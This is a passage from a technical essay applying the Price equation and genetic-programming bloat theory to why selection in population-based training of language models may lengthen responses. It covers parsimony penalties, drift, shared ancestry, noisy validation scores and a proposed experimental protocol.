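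The sum runs over all lengths ℓ, where Φ(ℓ) is the share of programs that have length ℓ and p(ℓ) is the probability that a chosen parent has that length. The ratio p(ℓ)/Φ(ℓ) is the expected copy number of programs of that length, so the sum equals Cov(w, ℓ). For example, if half the programs have 100 instructions and half have 200, and 60% of the chosen parents are long, the average rises from 150 to 160. Programs can keep growing only if selection keeps choosing long ones at a rate above their share of the population.

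Silva recounts a similar result from Walter Tackett, who found that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not grow when scores were ignored. This counts against Lee Altenberg's suggestion that crossover itself lengthens programs because they can grow freely but can't shrink below a minimum size. That effect would be part of the transmission bias and would continue without selection.

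Population-based training is a harder case because weight updates can also lengthen answers. To isolate the effect of selection, one would have to compare how much answers lengthen with and without it, using the random-copying control described in a later section.

Langdon and Poli showed in *Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem* that the covariance between score and the frequency of an instruction in the first few generations could also predict the course of a run. In the MAX problem, a program of limited depth must return the largest possible number using only addition, multiplication and the constant 0.5. Adding two halves gives 1, while multiplying them gives 0.25, so selection at first removes multiplication from the population. But once a program has built up numbers larger than 2, multiplication is better than addition, and the best programs need it near the root of the tree.

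The Price equation alone doesn't guarantee this result. The result also shows that a trait can be useful even if its early covariance with fitness is negative. Copying could likewise select against long reasoning early in a run, while the models still reason badly, even if long reasoning would help them later.

### Why longer programs leave more descendants

Selection lengthens programs, and researchers have proposed several explanations for why the longer ones do better. Some of these resemble the explanations for response length.

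Tackett's explanation was *hitchhiking*, in which useless code spreads because it sits beside useful code in a successful program. Length is then a by-product in the sense of Sober's distinction, and hitchhiking acts through the selection term of the Price equation.

Langdon and Poli's own explanation starts from the number of possible programs. In tutorial slides from 2004, Langdon summarises the finding that above a certain size, the proportion of programs that achieve a given score hardly depends on their length. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, so long solutions vastly outnumber short ones. For instance, the ant problem has only 12 solutions with eleven instructions. Late in a run, few children improve on their parents, and most of the successful ones only match their parents' scores. A search with no preference for short programs will then mostly find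 longer programs that score equally well.

This effect can appear in either term of the Price equation, depending on how the children arise. If mutation draws new branches from all possible code, children tend to be longer than their parents, which is transmission bias. If children have the same average length as their parents, the effect appears in the selection term instead, because the children that match their parents' score are longer on average than those that score lower.

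In the ant problem, length is also somewhat related to score itself. According to Langdon's slides, programs longer than 18 instructions score better on average than programs of exactly 18. But a random search must try about 400,000 programs of length 18 to find a complete solution, compared with 4.7 million of length 500. Selection on average performance can therefore lead a population away from the lengths at which complete solutions are easiest to find.

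Another theory is that long programs survive crossover better. Crossover usually damages a program, but it does no harm if it hits *inert code*, which never runs or has a result the program ignores. Suppose two programs have the same score and the same 20 working instructions, but one also has 20 inert instructions and the other has 60. If crossover hits a random instruction, it spares the working code in half of the shorter program's children and three quarters of the longer one's. If each program has four children and crossover doesn't change length on average, the children average 60 instructions. Selection then discards the three damaged children, and the average rises to 64.

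Both parent programs had four children, so the selection term for length was zero when they reproduced. It became positive one generation later because the longer program passed on its score more reliably. A researcher who looked only at the first round would miss this selection on length.

Terence Soule proposed that removing code is riskier than adding it. Inert code tends to sit in small branches at the ends of the program tree. Crossover leaves the score unchanged only if the branch it removes lies entirely within inert code, so that branch is usually small. The branch it inserts can be any size, because nothing in an inert region affects the result. For example, two children of a 100-instruction program might each receive a branch of 15 instructions. One loses an inert branch of 5 and ends up with 110 instructions. The other loses a branch of 25 that included working code and ends up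 with 90. Their average length is still 100, but selection keeps the child with 110.

Those ten instructions belong to the selection term if the census is taken just before selection, but someone who measured only the surviving children would count them as transmission bias. Silva describes supporting evidence from Soule and Robert Heckendorn, who found that the damage from crossover increased with the size of the branch removed but depended little on the size of the branch inserted.

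The newest theory when Silva wrote attributes growth in average program size to selection against very small programs. Crossover produces many of these, balanced by some larger ones, so it leaves the average size unchanged. Very small programs can hardly solve anything, so selection discards them in every generation and the average rises. This growth also belongs to the selection term of the Price equation, but it depends on crossover to keep supplying variation. Bassett and colleagues found something similar with the Schwefel function, where crossover had almost no average effect but produced the extremes on which selection acted.

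Researchers could not decide between these theories by showing once more that growth needs selection, since they nearly all predict that. They had to change crossover itself, and even then the results were hard to interpret. Silva reviews several attempts:

- Tackett used a less destructive kind of crossover. Growth did not decrease, which counts against protection as the main cause.
- Soule and James Foster accepted a child only if it scored higher than its parents, and otherwise kept the parents. This limited growth strongly, as the protection theory predicts. But Sean Luke objected that the repeated copying of parents could simply have delayed it.
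- When Soule also accepted children that merely equalled their parents, considerable growth returned. Soule took this as a sign of a second cause besides protection, namely the greater risk of removing code.
- Luke prevented crossover from cutting inside inert code, which took away any protection that such code could offer. The amount of inert code fell, but the trees kept growing because of clumsy code, which does run but could be shorter.

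Luke's experiment seems to be the strongest evidence against the protection theory, at least for tree-shaped programs. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, also found that protection doesn't fully explain bloat. They attribute bloat mainly to how scores are distributed among possible programs, which is the counting argument. Silva's thesis treats the theories as partly complementary, and nine years later there was still no definitive way to prevent bloat.

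### A penalty that cancels selection on length

Researchers can stop selection from lengthening programs without knowing why it does so. They usually apply *parsimony pressure*, which means subtracting a penalty for length from each program's score. Programs still grow if the penalty is too small, and selection favours tiny, useless programs if it is too large. Poli and McPhee used the Price equation to calculate how large the penalty should be.

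Suppose that programs reproduce in proportion to their score f, so that w = f/f̄. Subtracting c points per instruction changes the score to f − cℓ, and the selection term for length becomes proportional to

Cov(f, ℓ) − c Var(ℓ)

This is zero when c = Cov(f, ℓ)/Var(ℓ), the slope of the regression of score on length. Poli and McPhee call the method *covariant parsimony pressure*. It recalculates c as the population changes, and in their experiments it controlled average size tightly. They could also make the average follow a target that rose and fell during a run.

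For the eight language models in the running example, c is the slope calculated earlier, about 1.67 accuracy points per 100 tokens. The adjusted scores below apply the penalty to each model's difference from the average length, so a model with 600-token answers keeps its original score. Measuring length from the average rather than from zero shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking.

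| Model | Accuracy (%) | Length (tokens) | Adjusted score | Copy number without penalty | Copy number with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 400 | 60.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 57 | 500 | 58.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 59 | 500 | 60.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 59 | 600 | 59.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 61 | 600 | 61.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 61 | 700 | 59.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 63 | 700 | 61.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 63 | 800 | 59.7 | 2 | 1 |

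If the program still replaces the two lowest scorers with copies of the two highest, copies of models 5 and 7 replace models 2 and 4. The selection term is (600 + 700 − 500 − 600) / 8 = +25 tokens. The penalty has reduced the term from +75 but hasn't removed it, even though the adjusted scores have no covariance with length. Exact cancellation requires copying in proportion to score, and this program copies by rank.

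Ranking also makes the penalty hard to tune. At 1.9 points per 100 tokens, the selection term is still +25 tokens. At 2.1 points, models 1 and 3 have the highest adjusted scores and models 6 and 8 the lowest, so the term drops to −75 tokens and average accuracy falls by one point. At 1.67 points, the adjusted scores lie within 2.7 points of each other, which is less than 5% of the best adjusted score. Under the threshold rule of Xu and colleagues, no model would then be replaced, which would stop selection on both length and accuracy.

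When the regression includes both accuracy and length, direct selection on length with the penalty is −150 tokens and indirect selection through accuracy is +175. Without the penalty, these were 0 and +75. The penalty selects directly against length, which partly offsets the advantage long answers get from their association with accuracy. Copying also raises average accuracy by less, 1 point instead of 1.5.

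If the eight models reproduced in proportion to accuracy, the selection term without a penalty would be only 250 / 60 ≈ 4 tokens, because their scores are so close together. With the penalty, its expected value would be zero, but training would still add 35 tokens. In genetic programming, cancelling the selection term is enough to hold length steady because crossover does not change length on average. Under proportional copying, the penalty would have to be about 15.7 points per 100 tokens to offset the growth from training. It would then matter far more than accuracy, so a developer who wants short answers would do better to change the training.

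A successful penalty is not evidence that the extra length was a by-product. The formula for c uses only the scores and lengths, which would be the same whether longer reasoning raised accuracy or a better learning rate raised both accuracy and length. In either case, the same penalty would lead the program to copy the same models, and average length would respond in the same way.

### Small language models that copy themselves

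The nearest counterpart with language models is *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), which describes models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters that reproduce by writing out a *genome*, a text that is also a program. Running the program trains a new model on the text itself, and the new model can then write out the genome. A model samples each character from its own probabilities, so it sometimes makes a mistake, which its offspring inherit as a mutation.

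In one experiment, 100 such models each received the same compute budget. Each model divided its budget between training itself and producing offspring, at a fixed rate for each. The models were not scored in any other way. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5% to 92%.

The first mutation to spread widened the network slightly and raised the compute needed to train it from 15.6 to 18.5 trillion operations. The mutant could therefore produce only 21 offspring, compared with 24 for the original model, but 12 of its offspring were exact copies, compared with 2. Higher compute use spread even though it was itself a disadvantage, much as selection acted in opposite directions on wing length and thorax size in Lande and Arnold's bugs. Long answers could spread through a population of language models in the same way, despite the computing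 time they take.

Hintze then asked what happens to the parts of a genome that selection ignores. This required hundreds of generations, too many for a whole population, so Hintze followed three single lineages. At each step, several offspring competed and the best replaced the parent, even if it was worse than the parent. The three genomes carried different contents:

- A shortened version of the story *Moxon's Master*, which the models copied but never used. Selection favoured accurate and cheap copying, with a score of A²/C, where A is the share of offspring that could themselves develop into models and C is the average cost of training.
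- A list of 100 facts, such as the capital of France, which the model also learned to give as answers. Selection used the same score and ignored the answers.
- A controller for a simple game in which an agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The controller was a row of 64 letters, and here selection considered only performance in the game.

The controller handled 47.5% of the trials correctly at the start and all of them by step 107. In the lineage with the story, the resources needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. No beneficial mutation appeared in the lineage with the facts.

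Meanwhile, the unselected parts decayed. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of the 100 facts, mostly in the wording of the question, and the model still answered 84 correctly. The story had lost its title and many of its words. Even the copying machinery deteriorated in the lineage selected only on the game. At step 2, a mutation doubled the average computation used in training, from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion operations, and at step 97 another left the model unable to write three of the twelve letters used in its controllers. Hintze concludes that selected parts adapt while unselected parts drift, or change by chance.

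The conclusion fits most of these results, but the length of the story is a doubtful example. Two deletions cut it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, which Hintze counts as drift. But a shorter genome takes less computing to learn, and the score in this lineage rewarded using less computing. The deletions may therefore have been an advantage, even though the score didn't directly measure the story or its length. Two deletions in one lineage are too few to tell, so Hintze would need to measure the covariance between genome length and number of descendants across many competing models.

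The doubling of the resources used in training shows the opposite risk. The mutation persisted because the offspring carrying it continued the lineage. In a single lineage, every accidental change in the chosen offspring immediately becomes universal, so a trait can change greatly without giving any consistent advantage. Each lineage also ran only once, and training might have come to need fewer resources in a second run.

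Each new model in Hintze's experiments learns its genome from scratch and inherits nothing else, whereas a copied model in population-based training (PBT) inherits all of its parent's weights. Hintze also tried passing on the weights with small random changes. Those populations lost the ability to copy themselves, stopped changing, or improved a little and then stalled. Random changes to weights seem to be a poor source of improvement, and PBT relies on gradient descent instead.

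### What carries over to models trained by gradient descent

In genetic programming, selection has made programs longer even when their length wasn't scored, so the absence of a length reward in the code doesn't rule out indirect selection on response length. But most of the specific explanations for this growth, known as bloat, rely on features that language models lack.

Program length is the size of what parents pass on to their offspring. A language model passes on a fixed number of weights, and the length of its answers is part of its behaviour. Padding cannot protect an answer the way inert code protects a program, because answers are not cut up and spliced together. Little of an answer is inert anyway, because each token affects the ones generated after it.

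The counting argument applies only weakly to language models. A puzzle has more long correct answers than short ones, but a model doesn't sample them all equally. Earlier training makes some much more likely than others, and an idealised update leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged. If the number of possible answers were the dominant factor, we would expect answers to grow in almost any run without a length penalty. In the 16-learner run on Enigmata, they shortened and then levelled off.

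A more general version of the protection theory does apply. Population-based training favours models that keep their scores through the next stretch of training, because a model that deteriorates will lose its place at the next comparison. If stable models happened to write longer answers, for instance because of their learning rate, longer answers would spread one round later. The record for each model should therefore include its descendants' later success, not just how often the program copied it.

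The risk of removal may also have a counterpart in the cap on message length, a hyperparameter that the program changes at random. Suppose a model writes messages of up to 5,500 tokens under a cap of 6,000. Multiplying the cap by 1.2 raises it to 7,200 and does no harm at first. Dividing it by 1.2 lowers it to 5,000 and cuts off the longest messages, which may make the model fail its tasks. Copying would then tend to preserve higher caps, even if random changes raised and lowered the cap equally often, and messages could grow longer as a result. Xu and colleagues have not reported whether this happened, but it could be checked in their logs of settings and replacements.

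Selection against tiny programs has a counterpart too, when population-based training replaces ruined models that break off their answers early.

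## Chance, shared ancestry and measurement error in small populations

The evolutionary algorithm that Bassett and colleagues studied had 500 parents in every generation, whereas most of the populations that Xu and colleagues trained had eight models. In a population of eight, copying nearly always shifts the average response length a little, because the two models that the program copies rarely write exactly as many tokens as the two it replaces. A nonzero selection term may therefore be due to chance alone.

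### Dealing the copy numbers at random

A *permutation test* shows how large the selection term could be by chance. The copy numbers in the running example are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Imagine writing them on eight cards, shuffling the cards and dealing one to each model, while the lengths stay as they are. There are 420 different deals, all equally likely, and the selection term for each is

(total length of the two models with a 2 − total length of the two models with a 0) / 8

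Across the 420 deals, this averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 32.7 tokens. The actual value, +75, is the highest possible. It occurs only when model 8 and one of the 700-token models are each dealt a 2, and model 1 and one of the 500-token models are each dealt a 0. Four deals do this, so the chance of +75 or more, the one-sided *p-value*, is 4/420, or about 0.01. If a fall of 75 tokens would have been just as interesting, the p-value doubles to about 0.02.

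Smaller terms are much weaker evidence. With the same eight models, 43 of the 420 deals give +50 or more (10%). In the first invented population, models A to H, copying also added 50 tokens, and 29 of the 420 deals do at least as well (7%). Single replacements are weaker evidence still, because there are only 56 ways to pick one model to replace and another to copy. Five of them add at least as much as replacing model 1 with a copy of model 7 (9%).

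The test uses only answer lengths and copy numbers, so a low p-value doesn't show why members with longer answers were copied more. The same data would give a p-value of 0.01 whether longer reasoning raises accuracy or a better learning rate raises both length and accuracy.

### Drift

Biologists call change caused by chance differences in reproduction *drift*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* explains it with an urn of coloured balls. If a blindfolded person draws a large sample, its mix of colours will be close to the urn's, but a small sample may look quite different. Over repeated draws the proportions change at random, and colours disappear sooner when samples are small.

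The Price equation puts drift in the selection term because w is the number of descendants a model actually had. As Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, puts it, the equation is exact only in hindsight. Bourrat (2016), in *Explaining Drift from a Deterministic Setting*, follows Okasha in separating the two by expected numbers of descendants. Selection is the change due to differences in those expectations, and drift is the change due to random deviations from them. Writing ŵ for a model's expected copy number gives

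Cov(w, z) = Cov(ŵ, z) + Cov(w − ŵ, z)

Suppose models 5 to 8 are really equally good, and luck in the validation test decided which two the program copied. Models 1 to 4 are worse, but equal to one another. The expected copy number is then 1.5 for each of the better four and 0.5 for each of the others. The first term comes to 50 tokens, so the remaining 25 are drift.

The philosopher John Beatty pointed out that it can be hard to tell selection from drift when a weaker type happens to reproduce more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roberta Millstein distinguishes them by process, not outcome. A process is drift if the inherited differences between individuals play no causal part in who reproduces. By this definition, copying in PBT is never pure drift, because accuracy affects which models are copied, but it can still be random with respect to length.

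Rice derived a forward-looking version of the equation that treats the number of offspring as a random variable. It shows that chance can strengthen selection in small populations. Take two animals, one with trait value 0 that leaves 0 or 1 offspring, and one with trait value 1 that leaves 1 or 2, with even odds in each case. The expected rise in the average trait is 7/24, whereas in an infinite population with the same odds it would be 6/24. Rice also found that populations tend to shift towards types whose number of offspring varies less. *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits* (2024) also has a term for "noise-induced selection", which is divided by population size. These effects needn't worry us in PBT, because in Rice's equation they arise from variation in the total number of offspring, which PBT keeps fixed.

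Another of Rice's terms does apply, at least to forecasts. It covers cases where having more offspring changes what the offspring are like. In PBT, a copy gets altered settings but the original doesn't. Suppose the program has an even chance of copying a certain model once, and that training adds 30 tokens to the original's answers but 50 to the copy's. The expected total lengthening across descendants is (1 × 30 + 2 × 40) / 2 = 55 tokens. Multiplying the expected number of descendants (1.5) by the expected average lengthening (35) gives only 52.5, because it ignores that the average lengthening is greater when there are more descendants.

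### Copies are not independent

The permutation test assumes that each model was equally likely to receive any of the copy numbers. This assumption is reasonable in the first round, when the models have trained separately, but it fails once some models are copies of others.

After one round, the example contains two descendants of model 7, which both write 740 tokens, and two of model 8, which both write 840. The second copying duplicated both 840-token models and added 65 tokens. Permuting the copy numbers among the eight models as if they were separate gives a p-value of 2/420, or about 0.005. But the two 840-token models inherited both their accuracy and their length from model 8, so they aren't two separate pieces of evidence.

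A fairer test keeps families together. It swaps copy numbers only between the two pairs and among the four single models, which gives 2 × 6 = 12 possible assignments. Two of these reach +65, so the p-value is 2/12, or about 0.17, and the result no longer looks strong.

The problem gets worse as rounds accumulate. Suppose one model has an unusually good learning rate and also, by coincidence, writes long answers. The program copies it, then copies its copies, and each time the selection term for length is positive. Twenty positive rounds might then reflect a single coincidence. In another run the best model might write short answers, and all twenty terms would be negative.

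Eventually, all the models in a population descend from a single original model. If the program chose both the replaced model and the donor at random, this would take (n − 1)² replacements on average for n models, or 49 for a population of eight. The eight-learner run on Enigmata had 82 replacements, and choosing donors from the top-ranked models should speed the process up. Every model then shares any of that ancestor's traits that survive training, whether or not they ever helped.

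Copying also reduces the variation it acts on. With eight models, each random replacement removes 1/28 of the variance in length on average, so half is gone after about 19 replacements unless training creates new differences. Xu and colleagues' experiment with a nine-billion-parameter model on Nemotron shows how similar the models can become. The standard deviation of test accuracy across the population was 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 for eight models trained independently. Since the selection term is a slope times a variance, it may be small late in a run only because the models have become alike.

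### Replicating whole populations

The best remedy is to run several populations and treat each one as a single observation. Summing the selection terms over each run gives one number per population, and the test is whether these numbers are consistently positive. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) shows that such sums are exact for any sequence of processes, so the uncertainty has to be estimated by comparing runs.

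Suppose ten populations have summed selection terms that average 120 tokens, with a standard deviation of 150. The standard error is 150/√10 ≈ 47, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 227 tokens. That would be decent evidence that copying favours length, even though several populations would probably show a negative total. This reasoning holds only if the populations share no donors. If they all start from the same model, the conclusion applies only to that model.

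This takes a lot of compute. One eight-learner run on Enigmata has a nominal budget of 2,112 GPU-hours, so ten would need about 21,000. But a single run can be very misleading. If the variance in length stayed at the example's 15,000, one random replacement would typically shift the average by about 23 tokens in either direction, and 82 would typically shift it by about 209. Even the hypothetical total of 410 tokens used earlier is only about two standard deviations from zero, before allowing for families that keep winning. It therefore seems better to run ten small populations of models that need little compute than a single more ambitious one.

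Someone with only one run can still use the family tree. The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with one randomly chosen model from each family and see how much the answer changes. *Divergent Selection and the Evolution of Signal Traits and Mating Preferences* describes a similar check for mating trials that each produced one chosen and one rejected male. It compares selection gradients from both males in 64 trials with gradients from one male in each of 128 trials. Both sets contain 128 males, but no two males in the second set come from the same trial.

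Biologists who compare related species often study how they have diverged since their last common ancestor, because those differences arose separately in each pair. PBT is well suited to this approach because every replacement creates a new pair, a donor and its copy, with identical starting weights. One can then test whether the model whose answers lengthened more also gained more accuracy. This comparison removes the effect of shared ancestry, but the altered settings could still affect both length and accuracy.

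In field studies, much of what looks like selection can be noise. Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues (2012) report in *Synthetic analyses of phenotypic selection in natural populations* that most published estimates come from fewer than 200 individuals. They cite an analysis in which sampling error alone could account for about 90% of the variation in directional selection over time. If the selection term for length is positive in one round and negative in the next, the most likely explanation is therefore sampling error rather than a change in selection.

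### Noisy validation scores

Much of the drift in PBT comes from the validation tests, which Xu and colleagues keep small to save compute. They score two answers to each task. The table gives the largest standard error that random sampling of answers could produce, which occurs when a model has a 50% chance of success on every task.

| Benchmark | Validation tasks | Answers scored | Largest standard error (points) |
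|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 229 | 458 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron | 512 | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| Gaia2 | 153 | 306 | 2.9 |
| AppWorld | 55 | 110 | 4.8 |

At an accuracy of 80%, the limit for Enigmata is 1.9 points. The real figure is lower, because a puzzle that a model always solves or always fails adds no noise. If it were 1.9, the best and worst of eight equally good models would differ by about 5.3 points on average by chance.

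The gap thresholds in Xu and colleagues' replacement rule are meant to guard against this. The standard-deviation threshold never protects the lowest scorer, because the lowest of any set of numbers is at least two standard deviations (dividing by n) below the highest. Only the threshold of 5% of the best score helps. With a best score near 80%, it requires a gap of about four points, so luck could trigger replacements if the noise were close to its limit, but would rarely do so if the noise were half as large.

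Drawing donors from old checkpoints can prolong the effect of luck. Among 100 equally good checkpoints, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average. The checkpoint with that score can donate its weights repeatedly, which also spreads its response length.

Noise in the scores doesn't by itself favour long or short answers. It makes copying more random, which weakens real selection and adds drift.

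### When length and score share a sample

A more serious error is to measure length on the same answers that the program scored. This is tempting because the validation answers are already in the log.

Suppose that all eight models are identical. Each is right 60% of the time, and its correct answers average 500 tokens and its wrong ones 750, for an overall average of 600. In one validation test, two lucky models score 64% and two unlucky ones 56%. The lucky models got more of the short, correct answers, so their measured length is 590 tokens, while the unlucky ones measure 610. The program replaces the unlucky models with copies of the lucky ones, and the selection term appears to be

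(590 + 590 − 610 − 610) / 8 = −5 tokens

The models' true average lengths haven't changed. When the models answer new prompts, they all average 600 tokens again, so the four descendants of the lucky models seem to have lengthened by 10 tokens each. That adds 4 × 10 / 8 = +5 tokens to the transmission bias. The result wrongly suggests that copying shortened the answers and training lengthened them. The two errors cancel in the total, so checking that the terms add up won't reveal the mistake.

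An error of five tokens is harmless, but the error grows with the difference in length between correct and wrong answers. If wrong answers were 5,000 tokens longer, as they might be when a reasoning model gets stuck, the same luck would give −100 and +100. Replicate populations don't remove the error, because it has the same sign in every run.

*Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* discusses the same effect in animals. Good nutrition can improve both a trait and reproduction, but offspring don't inherit their parents' nutrition, so the trait doesn't change in the next generation. Likewise, a copied model inherits its parent's weights but not its parent's luck on one validation test.

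The solution is to measure length on separate prompts with freshly sampled answers. Xu and colleagues' system already tests models regularly on 998 other Enigmata puzzles and does not use the results in copying, so the lengths of these answers could be used without extra sampling.

If a log contains only validation answers, one could estimate a model's response length from its previous test rather than the one that triggered the decision. *Correlates of male fitness in captive zebra finches* describes a similar remedy. Biologists estimate an animal's inherited trait value from its own measurement and those of its relatives, but including the animal's own measurement lets environmental effects into the estimate, especially when there are few relatives. Leaving out that measurement largely removes the problem.

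Fresh samples still contain noise, but its effect is small. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 300 tokens around the mean for each prompt, then one answer to each of 200 prompts estimates its mean length with a standard error of about 21 tokens. This adds about 5 tokens of uncertainty to the selection term, compared with 32.7 from random copying. Past a certain point, money is better spent on extra populations than on extra prompts.

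Regression slopes are more sensitive, because noise in length increases the variance of measured length and flattens the slope. Dobson and colleagues warn that this can distort their comparison of slopes between and within individuals. Suppose the noise has a variance of 400. If true length has a variance of 15,000 between models, the measured slope between models is 97% of its true value. If one model's true length has a variance of only 1,000 between tests, the measured slope within that model is 71% of its true value. The measured slopes would then differ even if length affected accuracy equally in both comparisons.

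### Tokens or log tokens

The Price equation applies to averages, so one has to decide what to average. Token count is the natural choice if the concern is cost. But a model that writes 600 tokens on 99 prompts and reaches Enigmata's limit of 24,576 on one has a mean of 840, so a few very long answers could dominate the analysis.

Taking logarithms reduces their influence and measures proportional change, so going from 400 to 800 tokens counts the same as going from 4,000 to 8,000. Mean length and the mean logarithm can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the program replaces two 600-token models with copies of a 400-token and an 850-token model. Mean length rises by about 6 tokens, but the mean logarithm falls by the equivalent of a 0.7% decrease in length. Both results are correct, since copying has raised the total number of tokens and lowered the typical length.

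Mann points out that no Price equation can describe a change in a population's median. One can still use each model's own median response length as its trait and average those medians over the population, which is a good way to handle runaway answers.

The scale also affects how strong selection seems. With length as the only trait, the slope in the example is 0.005 descendants per token. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of length, as most biologists do, gives 0.61. Multiplying it by the mean, as Hereford and colleagues recommended, gives 3.0. On the mean scale, the gradient for reproductive success is 1, so selection on length would seem three times as strong as selection on success. Kingsolver and colleagues distrust such large values, which tend to appear when a trait varies little relative to its mean.

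### Testing many traits

Length is one of many traits that could be measured in a model's answers, along with the number of bullet points, apologies, equations or exclamation marks. If 20 independent traits are all unrelated to copying, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reporting only that trait would make a chance result look like a real effect.

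The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of traits, which gives about 0.2 for the example's p-value of 0.01 and 20 traits. This is too strict when traits are correlated, as length and the number of equations probably are. A permutation test can account for the correlation. For each random shuffle of the copy numbers, one calculates every trait's selection term, divides it by the standard deviation of that term over all shuffles, and records the largest result. The observed selection term for length, scaled in the same way, then has to be unusually large compared with these recorded values.

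The same danger exists with a single trait if there are many ways to analyse it. A researcher can measure length in tokens or take its logarithm, include or exclude ruined models, and start counting at the first round or the fifth, which makes eight possible analyses. Choosing length because it visibly grew during the run is also selective testing, since random copying makes some trait grow in every run. The solution is to fix the trait, the prompts and the method in advance, then run the test on new populations.

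Unpublished results cause a similar bias across studies. Kingsolver and colleagues found signs that biologists had left some non-significant estimates unpublished. Only 49% of the linear selection gradients they collected had a standard error, so they had to exclude the rest from their formal analysis. They recommend publishing the data for each individual. For PBT, that would mean releasing every model's response lengths, scores and parentage, which take up almost no space compared with the weights.

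## Experiments that show whether selection lengthens responses

In the eight-model example, copying added 75 tokens to the average answer and training added 35. Without selection, the average might have risen by some amount other than 35 tokens. Okasha and Otsuka (2020) point out in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the Price equation only describes a change that has already happened. To say how much of the change selection caused, one has to compare it with what would have happened without selection, which requires a causal model, meaning a set of assumptions about which quantities affect which others.

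### The difference that selection made

Okasha and Otsuka remove one cause at a time. Without training, every model's answers would keep their length, and copying would raise the average by 75 tokens. The actual rise was 110, so training added 35. Without selection, every model would have exactly one descendant, and the average length would rise by the unweighted mean of the models' own changes. The transmission bias of 35 tokens is instead a weighted mean that counts models 7 and 8 twice and leaves out models 1 and 2, which the program discarded.

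Let δ be the change in a model's own answers during training, including the change that a discarded model would have undergone. The Price equation then has three parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + Cov(w, δ) + δ̄

Here δ̄ is the unweighted average of δ over all eight models. Cov(w, δ) is positive if the models the program copies are also the ones whose answers lengthen most in training. Selection made a difference of Cov(w, z) + Cov(w, δ), and transmission made a difference of Cov(w, δ) + δ̄. Both differences include Cov(w, δ), so they add up to the total change only if Cov(w, δ) is zero.

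Suppose models 1 and 2 would each have gained 10 tokens if the program had left them alone. Then δ̄ is 27.5 and Cov(w, δ) is 7.5. Copying alone would have raised the average by 75 tokens, and training alone by 27.5. The remaining 7.5 tokens of the 110-token rise required both, because they came from copying the models whose answers then lengthened most. Selection therefore made a difference of 82.5 tokens and training a difference of 35. These add up to 117.5, more than the total rise, because both include the 7.5 tokens.

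This calculation depends on what value of δ one gives to a model with no descendants. The standard equation avoids the problem because w = 0 removes the value. Price set it to zero. One could also use the population's average, or the change that the individual would have passed on if it had reproduced. Okasha and Otsuka prefer the last of these for causal questions, but biologists can't observe it. The choice can matter a great deal:

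| Assumed change in models 1 and 2 | δ̄ | Cov(w, δ) | Difference made by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 25 | 10 | 85 |
| Average of the other six models | 33.3 | 1.7 | 76.7 |
| +10 tokens each | 27.5 | 7.5 | 82.5 |
| +400 tokens each | 125 | −90 | −15 |

In the last row, the discarded models would have started rambling if they had been kept. Without selection, the average would have risen by 125 tokens, so selection kept answers shorter, even though the selection term is +75.

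Okasha and Otsuka's calculation also assumes that the number of descendants doesn't affect δ. In PBT it can, because only the copies get altered settings. If the originals of models 7 and 8 gained 30 tokens and their copies gained 50, the average gain per descendant would still be 40. But without copying, each model would have gained only 30, so the average would have risen by 25 tokens and selection would have made a difference of 85. It is therefore safer to directly measure the change without selection than to calculate it from the three parts.

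### A proposed protocol

The protocol proposed below combines controls from biology, recent experiments on response length, and features of the system Xu and colleagues built.

1. Keep training the discarded models for as long as the copies that replaced them.
2. Run a second branch of the population that copies models by lot.
3. Shorten and lengthen the answers of saved models, then score them again.
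4. Run a third branch that copies models by a length-adjusted score.
5. Follow several traits that should be neutral, as a baseline.

### Training the discarded models

Biologists use Alan Grafen's term "invisible fraction" for individuals that die before anyone can measure them. *Detecting the "invisible fraction" bias in resurrection experiments* (Weis, 2017) describes a study of two monkeyflower lines, one bred for large flowers and the other for small ones. Among plants that survived to flower, the large-flowered line produced twice as many seeds as the small-flowered line, but ten times as many of the large-flowered line had died young. Counting only the plants that flowered would therefore have overestimated the advantage of large flowers.

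In the system of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, one can restart a discarded language model exactly where the program stopped it. Each learner saves a checkpoint at every training iteration, and the shared records also keep the hyperparameters and the optimizer state, the running averages that guide the next weight updates. The checkpoints needn't take up much space, because the learners train only a small set of added weights and leave the original model unchanged.

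For a single replacement, the difference made by selection is

(copy's later length − discarded model's later length) / number of models

In the example, the copy of model 7 ends at 740 tokens and model 1 would have reached 410, so the difference contributes 330 / 8 = 41.25 tokens to the mean. The copy of model 8 ends at 840 and model 2 would have reached 510, which contributes another 41.25. The total is 82.5 tokens, as before.

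This step assumes that the discarded model trains with the settings and hardware it would have had if it had not been replaced. Once a model's responses have begun to ramble, they get worse with further training, so the result depends on the training duration, which the researcher should fix in advance. Training also involves random sampling, and restarting a few models twice would show how much of the difference is noise. The main limitation is that the comparison covers a single replacement, so it doesn't account for the chance that a discarded model might have recovered and become a donor three rounds later.

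If there isn't enough computing power to restart every model, researchers can estimate the missing values from relatives, as Weis recommends for seeds that fail to germinate. A language model's relatives would be other descendants of the same parent. The discarded models' own trend over the preceding hours would also help. But it would be risky to assume that they would have changed like the survivors, because the program discarded them for doing badly.

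### Copying by lot

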